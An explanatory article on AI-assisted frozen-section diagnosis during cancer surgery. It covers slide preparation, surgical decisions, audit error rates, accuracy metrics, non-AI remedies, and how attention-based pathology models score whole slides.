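# AI-assisted frozen-section diagnosis during cancer surgery

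## What is a frozen section, and what does the surgeon decide on it?

AI-assisted frozen-section diagnosis uses machine-learning models to help read tissue from a patient who is still on the operating table. A frozen section is a thin slice of that tissue. Laboratory staff freeze, cut and stain it within minutes, and a pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue) examines it under the microscope and tells the surgeon the diagnosis. The surgeon then decides whether to stop or remove more tissue. According to the review *Advancements in Neurosurgical Intraoperative Histology*, Louis Wilson of the Mayo Clinic developed the technique in 1905, at first using cold winter air to freeze the tissue.

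The final diagnosis comes from the permanent section, a slice of tissue that the laboratory has fixed in formalin and embedded in paraffin wax. It shows the tissue more clearly than a frozen section does, but a pathologist reads it a day or more after the operation, when the surgeon can no longer act on the result without operating again.

### From the operating room and back

The surgeon removes a piece of tissue and sends it to the laboratory with a request form. Fotteler, Liesche-Starnecker and colleagues (2021), in *Socio-Organizational Impact of Confocal Laser Endomicroscopy in Neurosurgery and Neuropathology*, timed the steps for brain biopsies in a large hospital in southern Germany. On average, taking and packing the sample took 4 minutes 25 seconds, sending it through the tube to the laboratory took 1 minute 40 seconds, and the laboratory work, up to the telephone call, took just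 under 12 minutes. The total was about 18 minutes, though they measured each step only three or four times. Other researchers report averages of 30 to 45 minutes, which Fotteler and colleagues suggest may be due to longer distances or a lack of neuropathologists.

In the laboratory, the pathologist examines the specimen by eye and chooses which part to freeze. The choice matters because a removed organ may measure many centimetres, while a block that freezes well should measure no more than 3 to 5 mm, according to Wallace's *Frozen section overview*. Pathologists should not freeze bone, very fatty tissue, or any small lesion that the laboratory will need whole for the final diagnosis. *Pathological Diagnosis, Work-Up and Reporting of Breast Cancer*, the Central-Eastern European consensus on breast pathology, prohibits frozen sections of breast lesions of 10 mm or less.

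A technician sets the chosen piece on a small metal disc in a gel, covers it with more gel and puts it into a cryostat, which is a slicing machine inside a freezer at about −20 °C. The gel hardens around the tissue and supports it. The blade cuts slices 4 to 7 micrometres thick, thinner than most cells are wide, while the technician holds each slice flat with a cold brush or a plastic plate to stop it curling. The technician then touches a glass slide to the slice, which melts onto the glass. The slide has to go straight into alcohol, because even 15 seconds of drying can spoil it. The technician then stains the slice with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The staining times that Wallace lists total between three and four minutes.

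Roughly ten of the usual 15 to 20 minutes go on making the slide, which leaves five to ten for reading it, showing it to a colleague and telephoning the result. In *Diagnostic accuracy of frozen section biopsy for early gastric cancer extent*, the laboratory had a finished slide about ten minutes after each tiny stomach biopsy. The University of Michigan's 2002 staff instructions, *Frozen Section Overview*, also allow under ten minutes for preparation if one person registers the case while another picks the tissue and a third readies the disc. Laakman, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Frozen Section Quality Assurance*, timed preparation and reading separately for 1,992 specimens and found that preparation took significantly longer. A model that reads slides instantly would therefore leave most of the wait unchanged.

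The 20-minute figure also understates how long harder cases take. In *A Retrospective Study on Turnaround Time for Frozen Sections*, Rima, Santhosh and Roy (2022) reviewed 615 cases at an Indian teaching hospital. Cases with a single block averaged 26 minutes from receipt to report, and about one in six of all cases took more than 30 minutes. The delays came from extra blocks, deeper cuts into the same block, special stains and requests for an expert opinion.

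The pathologist tells the surgeon the diagnosis by voice. Michigan's staff must write the diagnosis down before they call, then name the operating room, the patient, the site of the specimen and the diagnosis. The answer is usually short. The College of American Pathologists' *How to Not Freeze on a Frozen* (2025) tells newly qualified pathologists that surgeons often need to know only whether a lesion is benign or malignant, and that the exact tumour type can wait. A pathologist who cannot tell may defer, giving no firm answer until the permanent section is ready.

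### What freezing does to the picture

Tissue is mostly water, which forms crystals and expands when it freezes slowly, stretching the tissue around it. On the slide, the crystals leave holes inside and between cells, and the damage is worst in watery tissue such as brain. *Freezing biological samples* explains that water sets like glass and does not expand if it freezes fast enough.

Priemer, Wysozan and colleagues (2023), in *Qualitative Comparison of Cryostat- versus Snap-Frozen Neurosurgical Intraoperative Consultations*, measured those holes in brain-tumour biopsies. They cut each biopsy in two, sent one half for a permanent section and froze the other, either in the cryostat or by plunging it into a liquid at −78 °C. The largest holes averaged 14.6 micrometres in the cryostat samples and 7.5 in the plunged ones; a red blood cell is 7 or 8 micrometres across. On a five-point scale where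 3 means distortion that still permits a diagnosis, the cryostat samples averaged 2.84 and the plunged ones 2.28, so on average both could still be diagnosed. But the same tumour can evidently look rather different depending on how a laboratory freezes it.

Cutting and staining also introduce faults. The blade compresses soft tissue, a nick in the blade tears it, and slices fold. Drying makes nuclei swell and blurs the material inside them, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Optimal Cutting Temperature (OCT) Compound and Water*. This complicates diagnosis because pathologists use large, odd-looking nuclei as one sign of cancer. Ozyoruk, Can and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Frozen Section to FFPE Translation*, note that artefacts can disguise malignant cells and make benign ones look atypical. In lung tissue, the air sacs may collapse and hide the earliest cancers.

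A permanent section avoids most of this. Formalin fixes the tissue before cutting, and paraffin wax supports it evenly. Winter, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Histomorphological Quality and Quantitative Cell Assessment*, compared the two methods on healing skin wounds in pigs. They rated cells as clearly recognisable in 89% of the paraffin sections and 44% of the frozen ones, and found 77% of the paraffin sections fully intact, compared with 22% of the frozen ones. The raters could see which method they were judging, and the samples came from wounds in only two pigs, not human tumours, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

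Fixing and embedding take 12 to 48 hours, and UC Davis Health's *Large Specimens, Including Cancer Resections* gives three to four days as the time for a full report on a large specimen. In that time the laboratory can examine many more slices than it can for a frozen section, and it can apply antibody stains, which mark particular proteins to help identify a tumour.

For these reasons, nearly every study of frozen sections, with or without AI, treats the permanent section as the correct answer. A disagreement between the two is called a discordance, and it can arise from a sampling error or an interpretation error. In a sampling error, the cancer was not in the slice that the pathologist saw during the operation, so an AI model reading the same slice could not find it either. In an interpretation error, the pathologist misread cancer that was in the slice or saw cancer where there was none.

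### What hangs on the answer

Surgeons act on these reports. In *Indications and immediate patient outcomes of pathology intraoperative consultations* (1996), Zarbo, Schmidt and colleagues asked surgeons at 472 institutions, nearly all of them American, about 9,164 consultations. About half were used to establish the diagnosis and so decide the type or extent of the operation, and 16% to check a margin, the cut edge of the removed tissue. The result changed the operation in 39% of cases. The mix of uses varies by hospital. At an Indian cancer centre in 2023 and 2024, 47% of requests were to check margins.

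The table sets out four common decisions. "Positive" means the finding that leads the surgeon to remove more.

| Decision | Example | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Can a second operation repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign or malignant | Ovarian mass | Needless removal of the womb, both ovaries, lymph nodes and abdominal fat | Cancer stays in place or unstaged | False positive: no. False negative: usually |
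| Extent of resection | Small lung cancer | Loss of a whole lobe where less would do | Too little lung removed around an invasive tumour | False positive: no. False negative: often, or by other treatment |
| Margin | Breast-conserving surgery | Loss of more healthy breast, at worst all of it | Cancer left at the edge | False positive: no. False negative: yes |
| Lymph nodes | Sentinel node in breast cancer | Needless removal of the armpit nodes, with a risk of lasting arm swelling | Cancer may remain in the armpit | False positive: no. False negative: usually, or by radiotherapy |

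Surgeons usually avoid taking a biopsy of an ovarian mass before surgery because the needle could spill cancer cells into the abdomen, so the frozen section is often the first time anyone sees the tissue under a microscope. *Adnexal mass* (2020), a guideline on masses near the womb, calls it reasonable in case of doubt to remove only the mass, without rupturing it, and to finish the surgery later if the permanent section shows cancer.

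Some surgeons instead do the full cancer operation when a test result is unclear. In *Concordance of intraoperative cytology with frozen section and final pathology*, Early, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested quick smears of loose cells alongside frozen sections in 15 women. The smear gave no clear answer in four of them, and all four had the full cancer operation as a precaution. Three had cancer, and the fourth had a benign tumour, which her frozen section had correctly identified.

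How much lung to remove for a small cancer is unsettled. Two large trials, cited in *Prediction of the pathological subtypes by intraoperative frozen section*, concluded that removing less than a lobe is adequate for tumours under 2 cm at the edge of the lung. *Development and validation of a model for predicting upstage* relies instead on earlier findings that patients with invasive tumours live longer if the whole lobe is removed, whatever the tumour's size. The trials are the stronger evidence, and they reduce the number of patients for whom the frozen section should determine how much lung to remove. A frozen section of the lymph nodes can still change the operation, because the European recommendation in *Local Recurrence After Lung Segmentectomy* is to remove the whole lobe if a nearby node contains cancer.

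In breast surgery, a missed positive margin generally means another operation. Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Frozen and on Time* (2018) reports second operations in up to 40% of cases nationally, compared with 3% at the Mayo Clinic, where pathologists routinely freeze the margins. The clinic made this comparison itself and used the top of the national range, and its surgeons and patients may also differ from those elsewhere. The review *Margin Matters* says many centres have given up routine frozen sections of the breast. Fatty tissue is hard to cut well when frozen, and guidelines for invasive cancer now accept any margin where no tumour touches the ink on the specimen's surface.

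The sentinel lymph node is the first node, or one of the first, to receive drainage from a tumour. Where surgeons still remove the whole group of nodes (a lymph-node dissection) if the sentinel node contains cancer, a frozen section lets them do so during the same operation.

In every row of the table, the false positives are the errors that cannot be undone. The College of American Pathologists therefore advises a pathologist who is unsure, and has no colleague at hand, to be conservative or defer, because a second operation is better than an irreversible one that the patient never needed. But "repairable" overstates how easily some false negatives can be corrected. *The Evaluation of Intra-Operative Frozen Section Diagnosis Accuracy of Ovarian Tumors* describes a woman who learned after surgery that her supposedly benign tumour was borderline, meaning between benign and malignant. Her doctors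 offered a repeat operation or close follow-up, and she chose follow-up.

### Measuring accuracy

Sameer, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Experience With the Use of Intraoperative Diagnosis*, compared 228 frozen sections from the Indian cancer centre with the final diagnoses.

| | Disease on final diagnosis | No disease on final diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen section positive | 74 | 1 | 75 |
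| Frozen section negative | 8 | 145 | 153 |
| Total | 82 | 146 | 228 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the test calls positive: 74 of 82, or 90.2%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it calls negative: 145 of 146, or 99.3%. The surgeon, who has only the report to go on, needs the figures that run the other way. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive reports that are correct, 74 of 75 or 98.7%, and negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative reports that are correct, 145 of 153 or 94.8%. The single false positive was a gallbladder with a benign overgrowth that looked like cancer. (The paper also describes two lymphomas that the frozen section missed and that do not appear in its list of errors, so the true number of misses may be higher.)

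Predictive values change with how common the disease is, even when the test stays the same. If only 50 of 1,000 specimens contain disease, a test with the sensitivity and specificity above finds about 45 of them and raises about 6 or 7 false alarms among the other 950. PPV drops to 87%, so roughly one positive report in eight is wrong, while NPV rises to 99.5%. A model that did well in a hospital where cancer is common can therefore mislead surgeons in one where it is rarer.

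Models usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a case counts as positive. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores rank cases, whatever the cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, we can score each positive report in the same table as 1 and each negative report as 0. The 82 diseased and 146 healthy cases form 11,972 pairs. The diseased case scores higher in 10,730 of them (74 × 145), ties in 1,234 and scores lower in 8, which gives an AUC of 0.948. The AUC gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, but a surgeon about to remove an organ cannot, so a high AUC alone is a poor reason to trust a model in the operating room.

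### Three jobs for a model

A model can advise the pathologist, who looks at the slide and the model's output and then gives the diagnosis. The output may be a suggested diagnosis, a marked area or a cleaner image. Ozyoruk and colleagues built a model that redraws a scanned frozen section in the style of a permanent one in two to four minutes. Twenty pathologists could not tell its images from real ones. The images are therefore convincing, but they may not be faithful to the tissue, because the model fills in holes left by ice. *A generative adversarial approach to facilitate archival-quality histopathologic diagnoses* (2021) describes a similar tool that a pathologist may use or ignore, like a fresh cut or a colleague's opinion.

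A model can also sort cases. It might put the most suspicious slide first, or flag slides that need a deeper cut or a specialist. The pathologist still makes every diagnosis, and a sorting mistake wastes time or attention.

The model's result can also go straight to the surgeon without a pathologist's review. The surgeon then acts on any errors, and the permanent section reveals them only afterward. A model meant only to sort slides can easily end up being used this way without anyone noticing. If it sets aside the slides it scores as clear and no pathologist reads them before the surgeon closes, the diagnosis for those patients comes from the model alone.

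## How often are frozen-section diagnoses wrong, and why?

About three-quarters of the studies published by 2011 found that fewer than 5% of frozen-section diagnoses disagreed with the final diagnosis. The rates ranged from 1.4% to 12.9%, with a median of 2.9%. The studies include a College of American Pathologists survey of 79,647 consultations at 297 North American institutions, so these figures do not come only from a few famous centres.

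### What the audits found

Pathologists who audit frozen sections usually take all the diagnoses from a given period, pick out those that the permanent section contradicted, and re-examine the slides to find out what went wrong.

Ferreiro, Myers and Bostwick (1995), in *Accuracy of frozen section diagnosis in surgical pathology*, reviewed the 24,880 frozen-section cases that the Mayo Clinic handled in 1993 and found that 2.2% of reports needed revision. Sampling errors that they considered unavoidable accounted for 1.6 percentage points, and changes in the degree of abnormality accounted for 0.5. Only 0.1% of cases involved an error that might have affected the patient's treatment.

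*Patterns of Major Frozen Section Interpretation Error* (Dehan, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) reports 199 discordances among 6,910 diagnoses (2.9%) over three years at an academic practice. Of these, 72 were interpretation errors, 34 of them major. The most common major errors were confusing cancer with mesothelial cells, which line the chest and abdomen, and misjudging squamous cancer or its severe precursor.

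In another three-year review, pathologists found 96 discordances among 3,675 diagnoses (2.6%), and a further 114 diagnoses were deferred. Most of the discordances were sampling errors. In 27% of the discordances, the disease was in tissue that nobody had frozen. In 45%, it was in the frozen block but deeper than the slices on the slide, and about half of these cases involved looking for cancer in lymph nodes. Misreading explained only 27% of the discordances.

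In the newest large audit, *Discrepancies with Final Diagnosis in Head and Neck Intraoperative Frozen Section*, Albright, Isaacson and Robinson (2026) reviewed 1,844 cases from 2020 to 2023 at the University of Iowa and found 71 discordances. They classed 48 as major, meaning that the correct diagnosis would have changed the operation. Pathologists misread the slide in 23 of the 48. In 14, staff had frozen the wrong piece of a large specimen, and in nine, they had not cut far enough into the block. The other two were technical errors, one of them a misunderstanding about the ink on a margin.

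In one of the nine cases, the cut was too shallow for the pathologist to see the cancer. The frozen slide held two pieces of tissue, and the pathologist correctly saw no cancer in them. The permanent section, cut from deeper in the same block, held three pieces and showed at least carcinoma in situ, a cancer that has not yet invaded. Albright and colleagues write that in some of these cases, the technician should have kept cutting because of the amount of tissue left in the block.

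The 23 misreadings were more varied. In one, a pathologist received a lymph node labelled as a possible thyroid nodule or parathyroid gland, recognised thyroid tissue and reported it as benign. It was thyroid cancer that had spread to the node. Nine misreadings concerned dysplasia, the abnormal surface cells that can precede cancer, which pathologists missed six times and overcalled three times. But pathologists grade dysplasia inconsistently even on permanent sections, so some of these errors may be disagreements between two pathologists over a borderline case, which a more accurate reader could not settle.

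### Why the rates are hard to compare

*Five-year review of intraoperative pathology consultation in a single institution*, a 2021 audit of 19,145 consultations, gives a far lower discordance rate than any of these, at 0.43%. The rate Dehan and colleagues found was nearly seven times higher. The audit's pathologists are unlikely to have been that much more accurate. Half of its discordances were major, which would fit a laboratory that mostly records serious disagreements.

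Deferrals can change the result even more. In *Intraoperative Frozen Cytology of Central Nervous System Neoplasms*, Kang, Chung and colleagues reviewed 454 brain and spinal-cord cases in which pathologists used frozen sections together with smears of loose cells. The diagnosis was right, or close enough, in 396 cases, wrong in 5 and deferred in 53. Accuracy is 87.2% if deferrals count as failures and 98.8% if they are excluded. A hospital can therefore lower its discordance rate by deferring more often. In the review of 3,675 diagnoses, breast specimens had one of the lowest discordance rates and one of the highest deferral rates. At the Indian cancer centre in the worked example above, Sameer and colleagues recorded no deferrals, and 3.9% of the diagnoses were discordant.

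The error rate also depends on what counts as agreement. Tofte, Berger and colleagues (2014), in *The diagnostic properties of frozen sections in suspected intracranial tumors*, reported 90.3% agreement in 558 classifiable brain cases at a Norwegian hospital. The frozen-section and final diagnoses matched exactly in only 50.7% of cases. In another 39.6%, the frozen-section diagnosis was broader than the final one or named a related tumour of the same grade. That may be all a surgeon needs during the operation, but a stricter auditor could have counted these cases as disagreements.

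Researchers also differ on what counts as a "major" discrepancy. At a group of Ontario hospitals in 2007, reviewers judged that 10 of 24 discordances could have affected the operation, compared with 48 of 71 in Iowa. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Frozen Section Diagnosis in Ovarian Tumors*, only 3 of the 33 "major" discrepancies had a clinical consequence.

The error rate also depends on the mix of cases. A hospital that freezes many pancreases and lymph nodes will have a higher error rate than one that mainly freezes breast and urinary specimens. The rate also changes with whether errors are counted per patient or per specimen. The 24 Ontario errors amount to 3% of patients but 2% of specimens, because many patients had several frozen sections. Auditors also rarely look for errors that nobody has noticed. Albright and colleagues, for example, did not recheck the cases that the final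 pathologist had marked as agreeing, and they acknowledge that this may have hidden some discordances.

### Brain and thyroid

Frozen-section diagnosis can also have a low overall error rate but perform poorly on the questions that surgeons find hardest. This happens with brain and thyroid samples, for different reasons.

Brain tissue freezes badly, and the samples may be tiny. For a needle biopsy, the Norwegian surgeons took pieces about 1 mm across and typically sent one or two for freezing and four or five for the permanent section. Frozen sections were 86.5% accurate in *A prospective multicenter assessor blinded pilot study using confocal laser endomicroscopy*. In a much larger series of 2,156 cases, cited in *Intraoperative Touch Imprint Cytology of Brain Neoplasms*, only 2.7% of diagnoses were discrepant. Most of the discrepant cases were tumours of spindle-shaped cells, oligodendrogliomas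 (a tumour of the brain's supporting tissue) and lymphomas (cancers of white blood cells).

Tofte and colleagues give separate figures for each tumour type:

| Final diagnosis | Sensitivity of frozen section | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Meningioma (tumour of the brain's lining) | 94.6% | 98.9% |
| High-grade glioma (fast-growing tumour of supporting tissue) | 79.1% | 91.6% |
| Metastasis from another organ | 78.9% | 98.6% |
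| Low-grade glioma (slow-growing) | 64.4% | 78.4% |
| Lymphoma | 30.8% | 100% |

Pathologists identified only 4 of the 13 lymphomas, though every lymphoma diagnosis they made was correct. The missed cases matter because lymphoma calls for early chemotherapy. Of 74 tumours that pathologists called low-grade gliomas during surgery, 10 turned out to be high-grade. Gliomas often contain areas of different grades, so the pathologist may have correctly read a frozen piece that came from a lower-grade area. Agreement was lower in repeat operations (81.5%) than in first ones (92.1%).

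Thyroid frozen sections are difficult mainly because a small slice contains only part of the nodule. Before surgery, doctors usually take cells from the nodule with a fine needle. A frozen section would be most useful when that sample is indeterminate, because the surgeon must decide whether to remove half the thyroid or all of it.

*Intraoperative frozen section performance for thyroid cancer diagnosis* (Goemann, Paixão and colleagues, 2022) covers 316 patients at a Brazilian hospital that performed frozen sections on nearly every thyroid nodule it removed, so surgeons had not selected which nodules to test. Overall accuracy was 94.9%, with no false positives. Among the 80 indeterminate nodules, frozen section identified only 3 of 12 cancers, a sensitivity of 25%. Accuracy in this group was still 88.7%, but calling all 80 nodules benign would have been 85% accurate. Goemann and colleagues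 counted deferrals as negative results. This is a harsh measure of the pathologists' performance, but it fits the surgeon's decision, because a surgeon would not usually remove the whole gland without a definite diagnosis of cancer.

Scerrino, Marcianò and colleagues (2026), in *Current Evidence, Selective Indications, and the Role of Lymph-Node Assessment*, attribute these poor results to follicular tumours, which make up many indeterminate nodules. A pathologist can tell a malignant follicular tumour from a benign one only by finding a place where it has broken through its capsule or into a blood vessel. That may require examining the entire capsule, which nobody can do during surgery. In pooled studies, frozen sections had a sensitivity of 43% and a specificity of 100% for follicular tumours, according to *The actual and future role of molecular tests in thyroid pathology*.

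Scerrino and colleagues also describe a Brazilian series of 2,040 thyroid frozen sections with 98% overall accuracy, but 11% of cases remained indeterminate. In another group of patients, whose nodules had already been genetically tested, the frozen section improved the operation in 2.1% of cases and misdirected it more often. The reviewers conclude that the evidence mostly does not support routine use in thyroid surgery, though they see a role in checking lymph nodes in the neck. If they are right, surgeons should not order many of the thyroid frozen sections that an AI model would help read.

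### How much could perfect reading achieve?

A model can correct only interpretation errors. In the audit by Dehan and colleagues, perfect reading of every slide would have removed at most 72 of the 199 discordances (36%), lowering the discordance rate from 2.9% to 1.8% of all diagnoses. It would also have prevented the 34 major interpretation errors, about one for every 200 diagnoses.

The same sum gives different answers elsewhere:

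| Audit | Diagnoses or cases | Discordant | Misread | Left after perfect reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year review, all organs | 3,675 | 96 (2.6%) | about 26 (27%) | about 70 (1.9%) |
| Dehan and colleagues | 6,910 | 199 (2.9%) | 72 (36%) | 127 (1.8%) |
| *Five-year review*, frozen sections only | 19,145 | 71 (0.4%) | 30 (42%) | 41 (0.2%) |
| Albright and colleagues, major errors only | 1,844 | 48 (2.6%) | 23 (48%) | 25 (1.4%) |
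| Sameer and colleagues | 228 | 9 (3.9%) | 5 (56%) | 4 (1.8%) |
| Ontario hospitals, 2007 | 1,207 | 24 (2.0%) | 17 (71%) | 7 (0.6%) |

The two audits with the fewest errors have the highest shares caused by misreading, so chance may explain part of the variation between audits. Judgement also contributes, because someone has to decide afterwards whether a speck of cancer was visible on the frozen slide. In the four audits with more than 40 errors, misreading accounts for between about a quarter and a half of errors.

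These ceilings also assume that the model never leads pathologists to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Because frozen sections are already right so often, even a low rate of such changes could outweigh the benefit. In Dehan and colleagues' study, 6,711 diagnoses agreed with the permanent section. If a model's advice led pathologists to change 1.1% of those to a wrong answer, the new errors would cancel out all 72 that it could have prevented.

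Counting discordances leaves out some ways a model could help, most obviously by reducing deferrals. The review of 3,675 diagnoses found 114 deferrals and only about 26 misreadings, so a model that helped pathologists reach a firm answer might benefit more patients than one that corrected their mistakes. It could not resolve every deferred case, since 22 of the 53 that Kang and colleagues counted involved inadequate tissue. For a follicular thyroid tumour, deferral is often the right answer.

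A model might also save time, although most of the wait is for slide preparation. It would save the most time when a pathologist would otherwise have to find a colleague for a second opinion. It could also prompt a deeper cut into the tissue when the slide looks incomplete or suspicious, which would prevent a few sampling errors that the calculation assumes a model can't prevent.

The largest omission from these studies may be hospitals without specialists. Dehan et al. and Albright et al. studied academic departments, where a pathologist can often show a difficult slide to an expert. Misreading may well be more common in small hospitals, which would leave more errors for a good model to correct. How many more depends on how much specialist expertise improves accuracy, and there is surprisingly little evidence on that.

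### Does experience matter?

Dehan and colleagues found that pathologists working outside their own subspecialty made 82.4% of the major interpretation errors. Pathologists with less than ten years' experience made 55.9%, and more experienced pathologists made 23.5%. These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how many frozen sections each group read. Where all the pathologists take turns covering every organ, most readings, and therefore most errors, will fall outside the reader's subspecialty.

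In the Norwegian brain study, the hospital's experienced neuropathologist read harder frozen sections than the other pathologists did, with gliomas making up 63% of the expert's samples and 46% of the others'. Comparing their overall rates of agreement with the final diagnosis, 83.6% for the expert and 89.9% for the others, is therefore misleading. Among low-grade gliomas alone, the expert's diagnosis matched exactly in 18 of 61 cases, and the others' in 4 of 27. That favours the expert, but the numbers are small, and the expert probably saw the harder low-grade gliomas as well.

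*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Frozen Section Diagnosis in Ovarian Tumors* reports no significant difference in discrepancies between gynaecological and general pathologists across 618 frozen sections. Of the 33 major discrepancies, 14 were due to sampling error, which expertise at the microscope cannot prevent. Specialists probably do better on rare or subtle tumours, but none of these studies measures the advantage well enough to predict what a model with a specialist's skill would add.

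### Reducing error without AI

Because sampling causes so many of the errors, the natural remedy is to examine more tissue. Laboratories can cut additional levels, which are slices from successive depths of the same block. The *Five-year review* recommends deeper cutting, after finding that the most common major error was cancer at a skin margin that the frozen slices had missed.

The evidence for a fixed number of levels is mixed. Albright and colleagues cite one head-and-neck study in which a third level slightly reduced discordance and another in which it made no difference. They suggest that spacing may matter more than number, and propose taking one level from the upper half of the tissue and one from the lower half. For margins, they favour cutting through the whole block. In lymph nodes, however, this could lose a tiny deposit between slices, leaving nothing for the permanent section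 to reveal. The hospital's discordance rate would then understate its errors. Extra levels also don't sample the parts of a large specimen that nobody froze, which is a particular problem for margins.

Surgeons can also take more samples. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic yield of intraoperative frozen sections obtained through robot-assisted stereotactic biopsy*, reviewed 89 brain biopsies in which a robot guided the needle. The first frozen section showed abnormal tissue in 71 (79.8%). When it did not, the surgeons moved the needle and sampled again, which raised the total to 82 (92.1%). Pathologists still misdiagnosed 8 of the 89 during surgery, including five high-grade gliomas.

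Additional stains can help pathologists interpret the slide. Immunohistochemistry, the antibody staining that laboratories use on permanent sections, has usually been too slow to use during surgery. In *Rapid Automated Immunohistochemistry on Frozen Sections Enables Real-Time Surgical Pathology Decisions*, Qvist, Elmbak and colleagues (2026) tested a fast automated version on 44 samples in Copenhagen. It identified the specific type of 25 of 37 tumours that pathologists could not classify on an ordinary frozen section, and it resolved all five unclear margins. The hospital has since adopted it. The study is small, but the stain directly shows information that an AI model has to infer from the ordinary pink and blue slide.

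Chen and colleagues used such stains during surgery for 38 patients, including 21 of the 26 with lymphoma. They misdiagnosed only two of the lymphomas, a much better record than in the Norwegian study, though the patients and methods also differed in other ways. The drawback was that results took 26 minutes on average and up to 62. Simpler stains may also help. *Staining collagen fibers in pituitary lesions substantially improves the certainty of intraoperative frozen section diagnosis* compared 159 pituitary samples that had an added collagen stain to 93 from before the hospital introduced it. Other changes in practice between the two periods could account for part of any improvement.

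A second pathologist can catch some misreadings, and Albright and colleagues suggest requiring a second review for high-risk cases. Checking the patient's earlier biopsy can also help and takes less work. In the audit by Dehan and colleagues, 47.1% of the major misreadings occurred in patients with no earlier material and 17.6% in patients with an earlier slide to compare, though the total number of patients in each group is again missing. Where no specialist is on site, a pathologist elsewhere can read a scan of the slide. Remote reading addresses the same interpretation errors as AI and uses much of the same scanning equipment, so a small hospital considering a model should compare it with a remote specialist as well as with its own pathologists working alone.

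Finally, laboratories can learn from their mistakes by routinely comparing frozen sections with permanent ones. *The value of monitoring frozen section-permanent section correlation data over time* (2006) followed 174 laboratories that reported these comparisons every quarter for one to five years. Those that took part for longer had lower discordance rates. They also deferred less often, so their lower rates did not come from declining to answer. However, the laboratories reported their own figures, and the more careful ones may have been more likely to stay in the programme. The average discordance rate was 1.36% and the median 0.70%, so a minority of laboratories did much worse than the rest and had the most room to improve.

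Such reviews can also help the current patient if they happen quickly. Gibson, Mutnick and colleagues (2025), in *Software solution for integration of frozen section quality assurance into daily practice*, built the comparison into their department's daily work and markedly shortened the time to find and resolve errors. The College of American Pathologists now recommends timely case review for pathology in general. But Dintzis, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction*, excluded studies that dealt only with frozen sections when they gathered the evidence for that guideline, so it supports reviewing frozen sections only indirectly.

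## How does a model read a frozen section, and how accurate is it alone?

A frozen-section model turns a scanned slide into a number, usually a score for how likely the slide is to contain cancer. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gathered 101,796 frozen-section slides from eight Chinese hospitals and an American public archive for a model called CRISP, which they describe in *A clinical-grade universal foundation model for intraoperative pathology*. CRISP is a pathology foundation model, a large image model that developers train on many unlabelled slides and then adapt to particular diagnostic tasks. Most newer frozen-section models work in much the same way.

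### From slide to score

A scanner photographs the slide at 0.25 micrometres per pixel, so a red blood cell is about 30 pixels across. The resulting whole-slide image is too large for a neural network to process at once, so a program discards the blank glass and cuts the tissue into squares called patches. Each patch is 512 by 512 pixels, or 128 micrometres wide. Zhao and colleagues took about 50 million patches from the 81,667 slides they used to train CRISP, roughly 600 per slide.

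The main part of CRISP, the encoder, converts each patch into a list of 2,560 numbers called a feature vector. The numbers don't correspond to anything a pathologist would name, but patches that look alike get similar vectors. Training the encoder doesn't require diagnoses. The training program makes two altered versions of the same patch and feeds them to two copies of the network, a "student" and a "teacher". It adjusts the student to match the teacher's output and updates the teacher as a slowly moving average of the student. The resulting vectors depend mostly on the tissue and little on colour or framing.

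The model then has to combine some 600 vectors into one answer. A plain average would drown a small tumour in healthy tissue, so Zhao and colleagues used a method from Ilse, Tomczak and Welling that gives each patch a weight, known as attention. For patch k with feature vector hₖ, a small network computes a raw score eₖ and converts it into a weight aₖ:

eₖ = w · tanh(V hₖ)

aₖ = exp(eₖ) / [exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ)]

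Training sets the numbers in V and w. The weights of all n patches add up to 1, and the vector for the whole slide is the weighted sum z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ. A final layer turns z into a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a slide has only three patches, and each feature vector is a single number that rises as the tissue looks more like a tumour:

| Patch | Raw score e | exp(e) | Weight a | Feature h |
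|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0 | 1.0 | 0.042 | 0.1 |
| Inflamed tissue | 1 | 2.7 | 0.114 | 0.3 |
| Cancer cells | 3 | 20.1 | 0.844 | 0.9 |

The weighted sum is 0.80, while a plain average would be 0.43. If the final layer computes 1/(1 + exp(5 − 10z)), the slide scores 0.95 with attention and 0.34 with the plain average. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model detects the cancer only if it uses attention.

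A single cancerous patch is harder to pick out on a slide with 600 patches. If it has a raw score of 3 and the other 599 score 0, it gets only 3% of the weight. It would need a raw score of about 8 to get 83%. This is one reason to expect errors on very small deposits, even from a model that recognises large tumours almost perfectly.

For each new question, such as whether a lung nodule is malignant, Zhao and colleagues trained only the attention network and the final layer, and left the encoder unchanged. They needed a diagnosis for each slide but no outline of the tumour. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning for multitask prediction on thyroid nodule frozen sections*, tested whether outlines help, using a different way of combining patches. Their model classified individual patches much better with outlines (AUC 0.911) than without (0.753), but it classified whole slides better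 without them (0.998, against 0.985 with outlines). Hospitals already hold a final diagnosis for every old slide, whereas pathologists have to spend time drawing outlines, so large training sets are much easier to build without them.

Researchers also use the attention weights to make the coloured heatmaps they show beside their results. A bright area contributed heavily to the score, but the map doesn't show why. A bright area also doesn't necessarily contain cancer, because the weights add up to 1 even on a benign slide, and a map scaled to the highest weight will always have bright areas.

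### Adapting a model to frozen tissue

Developers have trained most pathology foundation models mainly on permanent sections. Freezing distorts tissue, so a model can give a frozen patch a different feature vector from a permanent patch of the same tumour, and its final layer may then misclassify the frozen patch.

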